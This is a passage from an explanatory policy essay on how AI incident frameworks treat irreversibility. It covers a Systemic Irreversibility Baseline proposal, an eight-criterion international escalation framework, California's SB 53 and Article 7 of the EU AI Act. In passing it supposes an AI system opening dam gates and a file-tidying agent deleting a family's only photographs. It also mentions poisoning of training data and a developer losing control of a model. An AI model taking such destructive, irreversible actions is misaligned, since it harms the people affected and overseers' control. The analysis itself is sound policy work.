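The AI incident severity scale from MIT's AI Risk Repository, a public collection of AI risks, mentions reversibility in its category for environmental harm. A high severity rating for a polluted river may therefore partly reflect how permanent the damage is, as in the US military's standard.

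### Choosing who should respond

A proposal called the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline uses permanence to decide which part of government should deal with a harm from AI. It starts from the observation that investigations, fines and corrections work well when they can restore what was there before, and much less well when they can't. Severity alone therefore can't determine the right response. A harm crosses the baseline if it meets three conditions:

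- nobody can return the affected system to a state that works as well as before;
- the harm damages trust, credibility or the standing of institutions across many decisions;
- it spreads through networks faster than any authority can contain or reverse it.

The proposal then sends each kind of harm to a different set of rules:

| Kind of harm | Response |
|---|---|
| Repairable | Ordinary product-safety rules |
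| Irreversible but localised | Strict liability, under which a company pays even if it wasn't careless |
| Irreversible and systemic | Restrictions on how companies design the system |
| A result of automation working as intended, such as mass job losses | Economic policy, such as retraining |

The last row shows why permanence isn't enough for this purpose either. Clerks who lose their jobs to software may never find similar work, but a safety regulator can't fix a product that does exactly what its maker promised. The response here depends on what caused the harm, whether or not the harm can be reversed.

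The baseline also combines permanence with other properties, since its second and third conditions concern what a harm damages and how far it spreads. This can lead to odd results. Suppose an AI system opens the gates of a dam and the flood kills 10,000 people. The deaths are permanent, but they don't spread through a network. Unless the flood also caused large-scale, uncontainable damage to trust in institutions, the harm would be "localised", and the main response would be to make the company pay afterwards. A false rumour that permanently reduced trust in several newspapers could meet all three conditions and justify restrictions in advance. A separate threshold for severity would solve this problem.

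Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) include such a threshold in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They designed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. The possible results are "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer support) and "discard" (no international response is necessary).

The researchers began with 27 possible criteria. They made irreversibility a separate criterion because frameworks in health, cybersecurity and finance all consider it. They found that no AI framework yet used it as a separate reason to escalate. They counted the number of people affected as part of severity, and duration as part of both severity and irreversibility. Adding up scores would therefore count duration twice, but the framework is a series of questions, so the overlap matters less.

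Gomez and colleagues assess irreversibility in four layers: containment, restoring control, restoring the technical state, and restoring the state of society. Suppose hackers use a city's AI system to send false flood warnings. Engineers may be able to block the messages, regain control of the system and reinstall the software, but residents may still ignore the next real warning.

The criterion applies only if permanent damage in one country affects others. This fits the framework's purpose, but severe, irreversible damage confined to one country would not meet the criterion.

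The researchers tried the framework on ten incidents and got five "escalate" results, two "alert" and three "discard". Irreversibility contributed to two of the escalations. Both involved Russian influence operations, one that mass-produced fake news articles and one that planted disinformation where AI developers would collect it as training data. Cross-border spread and a pattern of related incidents also contributed to both, so the test doesn't show how much difference irreversibility made. The researchers chose the incidents and applied the criteria themselves, and they acknowledge that others might have judged some of the incidents differently.

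Permanence also helps justify the framework's early triggers, which are three kinds of event that lead to escalation before anyone has confirmed harm: AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. Gomez and colleagues argue for acting early when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is otherwise likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its effects. They contrast this with SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, under which the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then, the thieves may have made copies that nobody can find. Gomez and colleagues base their case for early action on severity, probability and permanence together, but they state each one separately.

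### The payments and the photographs under two frameworks

The table applies Article 7 of the AI Act and the escalation framework to cases B and C, which show how much the treatment of permanence can differ. Article 7 covers types of AI system, so its rows describe a benefits system that could cause case B and a file-tidying agent that could cause case C.

| | B. Three months without payments | C. The only copy of the photographs |
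|---|---|---|
| Article 7: extent of the harm | Large: 20,000 households | Small: one family |
| Article 7: easily reversible? | No, because it affects fundamental rights | No, because there is no copy |
| Escalation: where recovery fails | Society: the agency can restore the payments but can't undo the hardship | Technical state: nobody can restore the files |
| Escalation: likely result | Discard | Discard |

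Under Article 7, neither harm counts as easily reversible, but for different reasons. Finding a backup would change the answer for the photographs, but repaying every household the next morning wouldn't change it for the payments, because that answer comes from the legal rule. Someone could argue that losing the photographs also affects a fundamental right, such as the right to property, in which case the rule would settle both answers and the backup wouldn't matter. The Commission would still have a strong reason to worry more about the benefits system, because the extent of the harm is a separate factor. The Act already lists systems that decide eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk.

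The layers of the escalation framework are more useful to someone who wants to prevent a repeat. A backup is the obvious precaution for the photographs, but backing up the benefits agency's records would have done little for the households, who needed someone to notice the mistake sooner.

Neither case needs an international response if it happens once in one country. But another of the framework's criteria groups incidents that share a cause, so if the agent were sold worldwide and deleted the photographs of 50,000 families in 30 countries, officials would assess the losses together. The total might then be severe enough to escalate, while the benefits agency's mistake would remain a national matter.
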